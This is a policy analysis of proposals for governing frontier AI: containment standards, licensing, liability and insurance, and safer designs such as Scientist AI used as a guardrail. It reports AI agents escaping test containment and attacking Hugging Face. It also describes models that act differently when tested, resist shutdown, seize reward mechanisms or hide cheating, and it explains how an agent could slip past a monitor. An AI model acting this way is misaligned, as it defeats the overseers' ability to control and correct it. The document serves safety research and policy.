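After the attacks of summer 2026, another group of scientists asked for an oversight body with a more limited task. On 13 October, about 400 of them, from 34 countries, published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Hinton and Bengio signed it. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, said they were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing" and had consulted people in AI and computer security (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026)).

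According to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, they made four main requests:

- An international body should set containment standards for the whole industry.
- Developers should at first keep frontier models air-gapped, which means without any connection to outside networks, and under independent oversight.
- The body should keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public.
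- Organisations that build or test cyber-capable models should adopt strict containment standards immediately, without waiting for governments to set up the body.

BetaKit adds that developers would have to report every containment failure. Other laboratories could then learn how the system escaped and fix the same weakness in their own, as airlines learn from each other's crashes.

These requests largely avoid the specification problem. An inspector only has to find out whether a cable connects the test machines to the internet and whether an agent has reached a computer outside the test, not whether a model is about to improve itself without limit. The registry might also make red lines easier to write later, because its staff would have real cases to work from.

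LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk. If he is right, containment standards are what the industry needs, so people who doubt the existential risk can still support them, which is not true of any of the more drastic proposals.

Containment would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder, but it would not prevent the acceleration that worries Christiano, because a company could let an isolated model design its successor inside the same sealed data centre. A company that wants to sell the model also has to end its isolation at some point, and much would depend on who decides that the model is ready.

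The scientists said voluntary commitments are not enough. The previous month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House that has no formal means of enforcement. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more receptive, and had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports.

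That same week, on 11 October, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The block showed that an outside evaluator can do little without the consent of the country where the models are. An international body would face the same problem unless the United States had agreed by treaty to admit inspectors.

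### Governments at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, less than a month before the Global Call's deadline, states had not agreed on the red lines it asked for. The signatories had asked for the lines to be in force by the end of the year, but the campaign itself hoped only that by then the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing states would start talks on a treaty.

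The timetable began with the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February, where the organisers wanted states to endorse some initial red lines. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but it contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology (Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026). In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, insisted there that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety (United Nations' *From AI to 'killer robots'*). Of the participating countries, 111 had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

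Guterres set a new deadline on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, much as the scientists had asked in October.

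This would go a long way towards creating an oversight body, but it does not set red lines. The only prohibition Guterres pressed for was a ban on autonomous weapons, which he had long demanded. Shortly before the summit, diplomats in Geneva had extended their talks on those weapons to 2028. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). That is closer to the scientists' concern, but it is still a general principle without a specific rule.

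The summit ended with a political appeal. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and reported that Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a uniform model. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to meet the deadline.

A week later, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and insist that humans always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the guardrails he wants states to agree on, including prompt reports of incidents and independent checks on developers. Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham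 hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027.

That Friday King Charles III presented ten principles for AI, with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia in attendance. One principle is that humans must always be in control, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, had been a partner in the first scientists' dialogue three years earlier. The scientists' language has clearly reached heads of government and company executives. But "humans must always retain control" is the vaguest kind of red line, and there is no agreement yet on how to tell when a company has crossed it. Guterres's and Burnham's deadlines also fall about eleven months after the one in the Global Call, a delay that will matter if AI research is accelerating as much as the companies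 report.

Other states could go ahead without the two leading powers. The Global Call's organisers point to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which the largest military powers refused to join. But a country that gives up landmines gets rid of its own mines, and a country without a frontier developer has nothing comparable to give up. It can still set conditions on selling to its customers. In Beijing the scientists had wanted to make access to markets depend on compliance, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar proposal in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a country's market. This could influence the products companies release, but not the models they keep for their own research.

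Mottley wanted similar powers for small states. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said the right to stop using them has to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. To enforce that, Barbados would need a court whose orders the laboratory could not ignore, but it would not need the world to agree on a red line.

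## Licensing before release and liability after harm

Mottley wanted the power to refuse a model, and payment when one does harm. Two and a half years earlier, Bengio, Hinton and other leading AI scientists had recommended both in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They proposed licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model, and liability, a legal duty to pay for harm that its system causes. Science published the final version in May 2024. The paper's 25 authors included Russell, Yao and Zhang. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, it was the first time such a large, international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments.

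Bengio and colleagues' central idea is that developers should bear the burden of proving that a powerful model is safe. With current tests, evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. The developer would therefore have to submit a safety case, with a list of hazards and protections and claims that evidence could refute. The Venice dialogue also recommended safety cases that September, and makers of aircraft and medical devices already submit them. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts check the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false.

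The strictest requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and would relax if progress slowed. This lets people who disagree about the speed of progress support the same law, since a sceptic can expect the strict rules never to apply. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would need the power to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt development or deployment until protections are ready.

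All this takes staff and money. When the paper appeared, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had $6.7 billion.

### Approval as for medicines

Hinton now uses the FDA as his model for regulating AI. In a Guardian interview in autumn 2026, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said a company should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He estimates that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and he called a similar duty "the very least we should have for AI", according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. He does not expect AI development to stop, because the technology is too useful and profitable. In a podcast on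 6 October, he compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, according to Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026).

Researchers running a drug trial can use fairly simple statistics to put an upper limit on the risk of death. Suppose a drug has an unknown probability *p* of killing a patient, and all *n* patients who take it survive. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If researchers rule out every value of *p* that would make the result less than 5 percent likely, they can conclude that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 patients without a death, they can be fairly confident that the drug kills fewer than one patient in 1,000.

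To show that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a billion uses, an AI company would have to observe three billion uses without one. Even then, a product that answers two billion requests a day could cause nearly two disasters a day. The calculation also assumes that trials resemble real use, which is false if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Statistics could help a regulator assess frequent harms, such as bad medical advice. For loss of control, the company would also have to explain why the system won't do something that nobody has yet seen it do.

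Weighing good against harm is no easier. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) points out that experts disagree on what makes an AI system effective, and that clear evidence of specific benefits is missing. Suppose a regulator knew that a model would save 100,000 lives through better medicine. If the model also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, expected deaths would be 800,000 and the model would fail Hinton's test. At 1 in 100,000, expected deaths would be 80,000 and it would pass. The decision would depend on a tenfold difference in a probability that nobody can measure, and many people would reject even the smaller risk.

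*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with Carson Ezell, identifies two other problems with comparing AI to drugs, the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about what harm AI might do. A pill keeps the same formula after approval, but a developer can retrain a model the following week or connect it to new tools, so the regulator has to decide when it has become a different product.

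Hinton's rule also applies only at release, which is late. In the October podcast he said that a model stored as a file does nothing by itself, and that the danger starts when a company runs the model to test it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Drug regulation starts earlier. An American company needs the FDA's agreement before it first gives a new drug to human volunteers, years before it can sell the drug. An AI regulator could likewise require permission before a company tests a powerful model or uses it for its own research.

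### Bengio's licences and the bills in Congress

Bengio asked the UN Security Council for a check at an earlier stage than Hinton's. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require liability insurance. Developers would monitor all security incidents and report them through a shared system, using a common definition. He has also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies should show that their products will not cause harm, as they do for drugs, bridges and trains (openparliament.ca).

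A licence to train would cover the dangers inside the company, but as with a ban on superintelligence, the regulator would have to decide before anyone knows what the model can do. The regulator could reduce this problem by granting permission in stages. The 2024 paper recommends giving outside auditors full access from the start of development, and they could examine a partly trained model before the developer continues.

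In October 2026 Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig took their case to Congress in an Economist article that discussed the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the bill in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess the companies. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development work.

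This bill would require licences for assessors but not for models. A company could train and release a system unless an official concluded that a catastrophe was imminent and intervened. Bengio wants the company to justify the system before it starts training. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the bill would then let the developer proceed.

The scientists have accepted weaker laws before. In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig urged California's leaders to enact SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, while LeCun opposed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to yearly audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500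 million in damage. The four men called the bill the bare minimum and pointed out that it didn't require licenses or impose strict liability.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller dangerous ones and burden harmless uses of large ones. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The episode shows that Hinton, Bengio and Russell can support the same bill even when it contains much less than any of them wants.

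Other experts think requiring approval before release goes too far. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) recommends instead that government evaluators collaborate with companies and share what they learn. Collaboration probably gives evaluators quicker access to willing companies, but it doesn't help much when a company refuses to cooperate.

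American courts are another obstacle to licensing. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines whether a licensing system could survive lawsuits based on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators draft it carefully.

The Congress that meets in January will be more favourable, though probably not enough to pass licensing. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. They need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but to override a veto by Trump they need eleven, and about forty Republicans in the House. Wiblin sees signs of such majorities for compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection. Bengio could therefore get one of his demands fairly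 soon, but the licences and the insurance will be harder to pass.

### Paying for harm

Under a liability system, a developer can release a model without permission but can be sued if it causes harm. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence about training and safety decisions. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the model caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain dangerous even when people take care.

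In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposed strict liability alongside his caps on computing power. It would apply to systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and high autonomy. Developers could avoid it by showing that their system is weak, narrow or reliably under control, which would give them a financial reason to build such systems.

The Future of Life Institute, which he leads, turned strict liability into a model bill in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could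 claim the full sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost. Anyone who releases a model for public download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

These thresholds exclude many of the incidents people worry about now. The attack on Hugging Face apparently killed nobody, and unless it disrupted critical infrastructure or caused a billion dollars in damage, Hugging Face would have had to sue under existing law. The Future of Life Institute would still allow such suits.

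The 2024 paper had asked for less. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to be liable for harm that they could reasonably foresee and prevent, a standard close to negligence. But they included harm that foreseeably follows from releasing a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a developer that admits it does not understand its model would have trouble avoiding liability.

Insurance turns a possible future payment into a present cost. Imagine a company with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is

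$2 billion × 0.001 = $2 million a year.

If the insurer adds 50 percent for its expenses and profit, the premium is $3 million. Suppose the company disconnects its test machines from the internet and reduces the chance to 1 in 5,000. The expected loss falls to $400,000 and the premium to $600,000. The company saves $2.4 million a year, so the change is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The insurer also has a financial reason to check that the machines are disconnected.

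Governments would have to make the insurance compulsory because a small company might otherwise go uninsured. It could keep its profits in good years and go bankrupt after an accident, leaving its victims with little.

The example assumes that someone knows the probability. If one insurer estimates it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, they will calculate expected losses of $200,000 and $20 million for the same company. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, sees a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and he wants it to do the same for severe AI risks. This would at least make insurers write down their assumptions, though they couldn't estimate losses from past AI takeovers as they can from the many past terrorist attacks, because no AI takeover has happened.

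Insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that public policy should reverse this trend. If the law required developers to carry insurance that no insurer would sell, they would have to stop operating. Compulsory insurance would then work like a licence, with insurers deciding who gets one.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) suggests that the frontier companies jointly own an insurer. Each would lose money when another had an accident, so they would have a reason to enforce standards and review one another's incidents. But they might also want low standards if they all expected to profit from moving fast.

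### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

A company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). The table assumes a hypothetical company of that value and a 1 in 1,000 chance of each accident in a given year. The accident in the middle row is roughly the size of the botnet attack that Amodei fears. The last row represents 100 million deaths at $10 million each, a little below the value that US regulators place on preventing a death.

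| Size of the harm | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the company per year | Share the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | $2 million | 100% |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $300 million | 100% |
| $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.5 billion | 0.15% |

A safety measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk in the last row would prevent an expected $500 billion of harm each year. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $750 million a year, so a company that considered only liability would reject it.

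Even the middle row is optimistic, because a company's market value depends largely on future profits, and investors would sell their shares as soon as they heard about a $300 billion accident. The shareholders would lose what they had invested and owe nothing more.

Requiring AI companies to carry insurance does not guarantee that victims will be paid, because insurers can go bankrupt too. Governments face the same problem with nuclear energy, which Bengio has compared to AI. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to about that amount. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond it. Because the insurance would not cover the worst accidents, the United States relies on licences and inspections to prevent them.

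The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has developed the idea that courts could strengthen liability by charging extra after accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose an AI agent steals $100 million, and a court finds that the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, those deaths would amount to $10 trillion, so the court could add a thousandth of that, $10 billion, to the damages. A large company could pay this, and would have a strong reason to prevent the next failure. But the court would need a probability that scientists cannot agree on, and the penalty only works if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophe.

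Nobody could sue after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Hinton told The Guardian that with an AI takeover "you don't get a second chance", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, applies the same reasoning to insurance, bonds and compensation funds, which all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Liability is therefore a reasonable remedy for accidents that the company and the courts survive, but a poor one for the catastrophe the scientists warn of.

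### Hinton's objection to suing later

Hinton seems to reject the part of Bengio's programme that depends on lawsuits. He cites thalidomide, a sedative that companies began selling in the late 1950s and that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, to argue that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". He accuses the technology companies of wanting AI to be handled the same way.

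Hinton objects to replacing approval with lawsuits, but Bengio wants both. Under Bengio's system, a developer would first need a licence and would also have to pay if the approved model did harm. American drug companies already face both, since patients can often sue over a drug that the FDA has approved. Hinton also signed the 2024 paper, which recommends liability, and supported SB 1047, which relied on lawsuits after the fact and required no approval. The two men differ in emphasis and in how early they want the check, but a government could adopt both proposals in a single law.

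The proposals would conflict if approval protected a company from lawsuits. American law already lets the makers of some medical devices use FDA approval as a defence against many claims. Some proposals for AI would give developers partial protection if they accept outside certification. Companies may demand such protection in exchange for supporting a licensing law. It would remove much of the incentive that Bengio expects insurance to provide, because an approved developer would have less reason to fix a danger that the regulator had overlooked.

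A smaller difficulty is that a company that files incident reports gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so it may be tempted to conceal some failures. Legislators could make the penalty for concealment higher than the likely damages, or prevent plaintiffs from using the reports in court.

### Approval without enough knowledge

Critics of licensing also include people who fear a catastrophe and think that approval would not prevent one. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover and his colleague Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, consider a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If they are not convinced, the company must stop development until it has addressed their concerns. Amodei's outline for legislation, which includes safety thresholds and official power to block a model,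 has much in common with this system.

Westover and Sheffield argue that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement, experts would dispute the results, and legislators would struggle to write a standard. The companies would press for permission to continue. Westover and Sheffield think the companies would probably carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

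A false assurance of safety could be worse than none. A minister or hospital director has some reason to distrust a new model when only its maker vouches for it. An official certificate would remove that suspicion even if the model were still dangerous.

An examiner can refuse a product without recognising its danger, as long as the law puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, did not know that the drug caused birth defects. She withheld approval because the evidence of its safety was inadequate, and kept asking for more until doctors in other countries had discovered the damage. A regulator should likewise refuse a powerful AI model if nobody can make a convincing case that it is safe.

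Requiring approval can also create new knowledge. According to the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, cited by the AI Now Institute (2024), people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies would probably spend more on ways to prove a model safe if they had to do so before selling it. But this research may take years, and the regulator would have to keep refusing approval in the meantime.

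Westover and Sheffield's argument remains strong on this point. Kelsey had to resist a company that wanted to sell a sedative, while an AI regulator would face companies that have staked enormous sums on continuing. The opinion article in Common Dreams noted that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. The company also told investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", according to Kornbluh. A regulator who took the burden of proof seriously would have to refuse such a model while serving under a president who opposes binding rules. The law could help by stating that regulators must refuse a model when in doubt, but it cannot guarantee that they will have Kelsey's persistence.

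Westover and Sheffield's other main criticism is that a company can do harm without releasing a dangerous model. Thieves could steal its research methods, and waiting until a model is nearly dangerous may leave too little time to stop. The licence to train that Bengio proposes would apply earlier but would not by itself prevent theft.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend that laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator could then examine a company's security and its internal use of AI without first deciding how dangerous each model is. This would address the concern about theft and require fewer case-by-case judgements, but someone would still have to decide when the company may proceed.

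Licensing can therefore survive the criticism if its supporters accept that a strict version would slow AI development. Hinton calls regulation a steering wheel, but an honest regulator would also have to slow developers down as long as none can make a convincing safety case for its strongest systems. Some kinds of AI would be slowed less than others because, as Bengio and colleagues observed, safety is easier to demonstrate when a system's capabilities are limited. A strict rule would reward developers for building systems whose safety they can show, and Bengio has made designing one his main work.

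## Non-agentic AI and other changes of design

Bengio proposes a non-agentic design called Scientist AI, meaning it would answer questions and make predictions but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Hinton and Russell also want developers to build a different kind of AI, but both would let it have goals. Hinton wants it to care about people, while Russell wants it to stay uncertain about what people want, so that it accepts correction.

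### Goals as the source of the danger

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it; ways to act on the world, such as an internet connection; and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs has no preference about how many cats there are. They think taking away any one of the three would prevent most losses of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals and be able to do almost nothing except answer questions.

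Developers currently give models goals by training them to imitate human writing, including that of people who lie or want power, and then rewarding them for answers that people like or actions that solve a problem. Bengio and colleagues see several ways for this to go wrong. Nobody can write down the difference between right and wrong without leaving loopholes, and a more capable agent will find more of them. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Whatever its goal, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gains resources, so it may resist shutdown even though nobody trained it to. In the extreme case, it could seize the mechanism that issues its rewards and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back.

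Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* pointed out that when Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, nearly all the evidence of such behaviour came from experiments set up in ways that encouraged it. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was a real case, but it supports the argument about loopholes more than the one about self-preservation.

### How Scientist AI would reach an answer

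The system would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to simpler ones. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the weight.

The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns 0.05.

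To produce such a figure, the system combines the predictions of many theories. Suppose engineers ask how likely a new chemical plant is to explode. One theory, with a weight of 90 percent, puts the chance at 0.1 percent. Another, with a weight of 10 percent, puts it at 40 percent. A system that used only the better theory would answer 0.1 percent. The inference machine would answer

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.09%.

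This is about forty times higher, and the engineers would probably redesign the plant. But if the world model had never generated the second theory, the engineers would have had no warning. Bengio and colleagues concede that no system can search every possible theory, but they would at least supply the model with all the theories that scientists have already proposed.

Two other features should keep the system from developing goals. It keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a plan across them. It also treats human writing as something to explain rather than imitate. If a minister writes that a dam is safe, the system learns only that the minister wrote this, and it estimates separately whether the dam is safe.

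### Checking an agent's actions

Bengio accepts that companies may build powerful agents despite the risks, so he also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would break at least one safety rule, taking into account the plausible readings of the rules. If the probability is above a set limit, the guardrail blocks the action.

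The table compares two guardrails for a hypothetical agent that maintains a hospital's computers. One blocks any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, and the other sets the limit at 1 in 10,000.

| Real risk of the action | Guardrail's estimate | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 (correct) | Block | Block |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 (ten times too low) | Allow | Block |
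| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 (correct) | Allow | Block |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 (ten times too high) | Block | Block |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 (ten times too high) | Allow | Allow |

If an estimate is ten times too low, the looser limit lets a dangerous action through. The stricter limit blocks that action, but also blocks another that the looser limit would rightly have allowed. Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter limit whenever the system's estimate is uncertain. The hospital's agent would then be safer but get less done.

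Even with a strict limit on the risk of each action, the total risk grows as the agent acts. If the agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 10 percent a day and 95 percent a month. Most actions would be far safer than the limit, but the hospital would still need a separate limit for the agent's work as a whole.

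The guardrail's errors may also not be random. If it badly underestimated the risk of only one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that proposed 5,000 different dangerous plans would almost certainly get one past it. For this reason Bengio wants the guardrail to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, as he put it in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Suspending an agent after a few blocked proposals would also help.

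*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave a more exact rule for when the system should withhold an answer. The system compares the probability of harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it says nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that they will, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the figure.

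The rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 percent if the system withholds the answer and 30 percent if it releases it. The odds of harm are then 0.01/0.99, or about 0.010, without the answer and 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, with it, so releasing the answer multiplies the odds by about 42. Under a rule that withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds, the system would refuse. But if it wrongly estimated the chance of harm after release at 1.5 percent, its estimate of the odds would rise by only about half, and the user would get the answer.

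This way of measuring harm can block an answer that adds little danger and release one that adds far more. An answer that raised the risk of a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would multiply the odds by ten, so the system would withhold it. An answer that raised the risk from 40 to 50 percent would multiply the odds by only 1.5, so the system would release it. A lower threshold would block the second answer but also many harmless ones. Designers could instead add a limit on the absolute increase in risk.

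### What LawZero has produced

LawZero started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers. In July 2026 it reported a donation of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). In September it announced that the funding from Canada and Germany, up to 300 million Canadian dollars, would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development in that announcement, and by late 2026 most of what it had published about the system was theory.

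The most substantial result is the July paper, in which Bengio and his co-authors try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They require that training never reward the system for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the reason with the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. If developers rewarded an AI for predictions that came true after release, it might also learn to make its predictions come true. Bengio and his co-authors therefore train the system only on a fixed set of past data, although it can still predict the effects of its answers when someone asks.

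The mathematical result is an upper bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, and *C* is the factor by which training might raise that share. The researchers expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. If it took 40 such errors, and a random predictor had an even chance of making each, about one predictor in a trillion would make them all. If training made that combination a thousand times more likely, the risk would still be about one in a billion.

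These numbers are only an illustration, and the researchers argue that *C* and *R* are small but have not measured them for a real system. A predictor could also make all 40 errors because it had learned one false principle about computer security. The bound would still hold, but *C* or *R* might be much larger than expected.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The design depends on sorting ordinary text into facts and claims, and they have no finished method for doing this. Their result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. If its assumptions are correct, the result makes a hidden goal inside the predictor less likely, but it doesn't show that the whole system would be safe to use.

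LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one of several sentences, then asked it which one. The models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained and change its behaviour. This helps explain why Bengio distrusts tests of behaviour, but it is not evidence that his alternative works.

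Events have since pushed him towards quicker results. He told CBS News that LawZero now has shorter-term goals, above all to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not lead it to cheat and hide the cheating. He compares such an AI to a driver who believes that God is always watching and so keeps to the speed limit everywhere, not just near speed detectors. Because that driver still has a destination, the comparison describes an honest agent better than a system without goals, and the near-term work may turn out to be less radical than the original plan.

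### Hinton's caring machines

Hinton doubts that people can keep control of agents much more intelligent than themselves. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that such agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, whatever their purpose. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like "maternal instincts", though he admitted he did not know how. In July 2026 he advised state lawmakers to require "intrinsically good" behaviour from AI.

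If this approach worked, it would have an advantage over a guardrail, because people would not need to outwit or restrain a system that did not want to harm them. The system would also have a reason to keep its good intentions, much as a loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child.

But developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, so a system that only acts kindly earns the same reward as one that cares. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that benevolent AI would be desirable, but that it was unclear how to create it with current training methods. Legislators would have a similar problem if they required benevolence, because a model that recognised a test of its kindness could pass without being kind. Hinton's proposal is a reasonable research aim, but it does not yet give engineers a clear way to build such a system or inspectors a reliable way to check for one.

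### Russell's uncertain machines

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine infers that it was probably about to do something unwanted, which gives it a reason to let the person switch it off.

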